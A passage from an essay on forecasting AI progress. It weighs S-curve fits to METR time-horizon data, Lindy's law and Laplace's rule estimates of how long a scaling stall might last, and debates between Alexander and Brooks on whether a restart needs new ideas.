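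Fitting a curve to the data has not worked better. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, University of Pennsylvania) argued that METR's measurements supported a plateau as well as they supported exponential growth. The paper fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so by this fit growth was already slowing. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but this measure puts METR's curve at a disadvantage because METR fitted it to the logarithms of the horizons.

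An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the bend. GPT-5, released two months after the bend, had a horizon of 137 minutes, so a curve that fitted it closely could not have a ceiling much above four and a half hours. Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the paper, had a horizon above that ceiling even at the low end of Cotra's range. There was already a sign in December 2025 that the ceiling was too low, when METR added Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, but Ge and colleagues did not include it.

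They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which a system's ability is its basic skill multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. In this model, growth in basic skill began to slow in November 2024, and growth in reasoning was due to slow from June 2026. Its forecast matched METR's trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. But Faisal reported that the horizon was still growing quickly in November, so this forecast was wrong too.

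Ge and colleagues said they were only showing how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that the data could not rule out a plateau. But their theory is hard to refute because it allows for new breakthroughs, and any continued progress could count as a breakthrough.

Other forecasters have predicted that a trend would level off sooner than it did. Alexander's examples include United Nations projections of birth rates and official forecasts of solar power. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an S-curve that the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted to internet use in 2005. The curve levelled off at 72% of the population, but about 92% of Americans are now online. These examples were chosen because the forecasts failed, and a 1960 prediction that airliners would stop getting faster would have been right. Still,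 the failures show how hard it is to predict when a trend will level off.

METR's trend is imperfect. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. That makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but not the recent growth, which came on longer tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so the pace of growth is better established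 than the level.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises more direct evidence from a METR study of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and it observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Data on real work inside OpenAI show slower growth, as Naam points out, but there is still growth. A chance somewhat below 22% that a stall begins by the end of 2028 therefore seems reasonable. The estimate should not be much lower, mainly because the companies depend on investors.

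### Estimating how long a stall would last

Lindy's law cannot help forecast the length of a stall that has not begun, because its formula gives a stall of age zero no chance of lasting any time. After one year, the law would give the stall a 1/10 chance of reaching ten years in total, and after five years, an even chance. Until a stall is under way, forecasters need the durations of past stalls.

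Take the chance that a stall lasts more than ten years. If the second AI winter ended in 1993, both winters were shorter than that. Two cases are too few to conclude that the chance is zero, and Laplace's rule avoids this. If s of n past cases had some outcome, the chance that the next one does is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

If neither AI winter lasted longer than ten years, the estimated probability that a stall would last that long is 1/4, or 25%. If the second winter lasted until 2000, one of the two did, and the estimate rises to 2/4, or 50%. In AI Impacts' wider set of 18 plateaus, about 78% lasted longer than ten years.

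A forecaster who thinks both sets are relevant can take a weighted average. If the winters get weight w, the chance is w × 25% + (1 − w) × 78%, or w × 50% + (1 − w) × 78% with the higher figure for the winters.

| Weight on the AI winters | Second winter ended in 1993 | Second winter ended in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 53% |
| 50% | 51% | 64% |
| 10% | 72% | 75% |

AI Impacts left out short pauses, and people would probably not call a two-year dip a winter, so these percentages apply only to a stall that has already lasted five years. For a stall that has not started, the full calculation is:

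chance that a stall begins × chance that it reaches five years × chance that it then passes ten

With Alexander's 22% and the middle weight, the chance that a stall of more than ten years begins within two years is about 11% if every stall reaches five years, and under 6% if only half do. Nobody has good data on what share of stalls reach five years.

Laplace's rule is also unreliable with only two cases. Neither winter lasted 25 years, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a stall longer than that. It gives the same chance of a stall longer than a century, which is absurd. AI Impacts chose the series in its wider dataset in a way that favours long plateaus, so its 78% is probably too high.

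### Choosing the weight

The feature scores can shift the weight but cannot determine it. The most informative feature is slow iteration, which AI lacks. It was present in all four technologies where progress has not resumed and in one of the four where it has. By Laplace's rule, the chance of lacking slow iteration is 1/6 in the first group and 4/6 in the second. Someone who began with even odds that AI belongs in the second group would therefore move to 80%.

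That 80% applies to eventual recovery, which can take well over ten years. The plateaus that AI most resembles, in light intensity and land speed, lasted 19 and 24 years, so the 80% should not be used as the weight on the winters. Doing so would reduce the chance of passing ten years to 36%. AI's scores are a stronger reason to doubt a fifty-year stall than a fifteen-year one.

The cause of the stall would be better evidence for setting the weight. The winters were slumps in funding, and chess programs kept improving through both. If investors withdrew while larger models were still becoming more useful, the stall would more closely resemble the winters, and giving them a weight of 70% or more would make sense. If larger models stopped becoming more useful, AI Impacts' cases of capability plateaus should get most of the weight. Until we know the cause, a weight near 50% is defensible, but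 only as a compromise between two very different forecasts.

### Whether a restart would need a new idea

If larger models stopped becoming more useful, the length of the stall would depend on how quickly researchers found another approach. Alexander expects them to find one quickly. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that the leading companies have little reason to risk money on unproven ideas while the current method works. If it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already had, and after "a few months of confusion" scaling would continue.

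He also applies Lindy's law to the wait for a new idea. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it takes three or less. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it takes about five or less. Alexander uses these figures to argue that even if human-level AI needs a new idea, we can't assume it is far off.

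The same formula, however, gives a 9/19 (47%) chance of waiting more than ten years for another idea as important as the transformer, and a 16/26 (62%) chance for one as important as deep learning. If only an idea of that size could end a stall, Alexander's rule would support a long stall about as well as a short one.

He thinks these estimates are too long, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI will increasingly help them. But Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity across many fields halves about every 13 years, so a field needs more and more researchers just to keep up its pace. A loss of funding would reduce the number of AI researchers when the field most needed more of them.

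Recent history gives Alexander some support. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, two months before basic skill started to level off in Ge and colleagues' model. If they were right about basic skill, the next idea arrived before gains from the old one slowed. The transformer was introduced in 2017, and ChatGPT followed five years later, mostly because developers had to scale up. Developers now have far more computing power, so they could test a new design at full size much sooner.

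Some readers of Astral Codex Ten thought the missing idea was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. One cited an argument that developers cannot add this to a model trained to imitate text and would have to build it in from the start. Another replied that the obstacle was mostly practical, since companies replace their models every few months and would have to retrain each customer's version. A stall would give companies a good reason to remove a practical obstacle, but if continual learning needs a new kind of model, developing one would take more than a few months.

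The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a much longer wait. His essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, apparently from 2020, compares deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Aircraft transformed war, trade and travel, and he expected AI to have effects on that scale. But he compared achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better aircraft would never get there, because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles.

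Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the equivalent of gravity is for human-level AI. If the Earth were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. Researchers cannot estimate how hard human-level AI will be until they know what kind of technology it requires.

The rapid progress since 2020 does not refute this, because Brooks expected today's methods to achieve a great deal. But the analogy cannot show that AI needs a different technology, and he admits that he believed this before he looked for an analogy. The analogy also doesn't indicate how long the wait for a new technology would be. Rocket builders started work before aircraft reached their limits. Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, 42 years before people flew to the Moon. If an early version of the technology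 AI needs already exists in some laboratory, much of the wait may be over.

Another difference, which a reader of Brooks's essay pointed out, is that systems short of human-level AI are useful, whereas there is nothing worth stopping for between the Earth and the Moon. Companies can sell these systems and use the money to look for the next idea, so AI progress need not depend on one government's support the way the Moon flights did.

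Alexander and Brooks could each be right about a different kind of stall. Companies might get past a shortage of training text within months, using methods they have already tried, but a limit on what neural networks can learn could take decades to overcome.

### Objections to reference classes

Every case belongs to many reference classes, and the probability depends on which one is used. A scaling stall would be a slump in AI, a plateau in a technology, a fall in corporate investment and an event in the computer industry. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that this problem affects every account of probability, not just those based on counting past cases. He proposes treating probabilities as always relative to something. On that view, "25% given the winters" and "78% given the plateaus" are both legitimate, and there is no single correct probability.

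This freedom makes it easy to choose a class that suits a conclusion, such as the winters for a short stall or Concorde and fusion for a long one. Fisher and Severini find that disagreements about AI's long-run future depend more on people's views of history than on technical facts. For example, the futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but believes that a steeper one always comes next, while Modis thinks the whole sequence levels off. Their dispute resembles the one between Alexander and Brooks, and data on today's models cannot settle it.

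Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argues that people misuse the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from the record of similar cases. He says people now also use it for extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts or dismissing anything that sounds strange, and that these practices get credit only the original method has earned. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method used. By that standard, Alexander's 22% is a calculation from the age of one trend and Brooks's comparison with rockets is a single analogy, so neither has the support that a large set of similar cases would give.

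The original method has a good record. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often described writing a school textbook with colleagues in the 1970s. They expected to finish in about two years. Then one of them recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took another eight years. Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for large construction projects, and Britain's Department for Transport adopted it in 2004. Planners look at how far costs overran on finished projects of the same kind and adjust their own estimate to match.

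Kahneman and Flyvbjerg argue that people who look only at the details of their own case are usually too optimistic. That is a good reason to distrust a promise that AI companies would recover within months, since the companies know their plans much better than they know how those plans could fail. But Flyvbjerg can compare thousands of finished projects with agreed start and end dates. AI has had two winters, and analysts disagree by seven years about when one of them ended. Changing that date doubles the estimate based on the winters from 25% to 50%.
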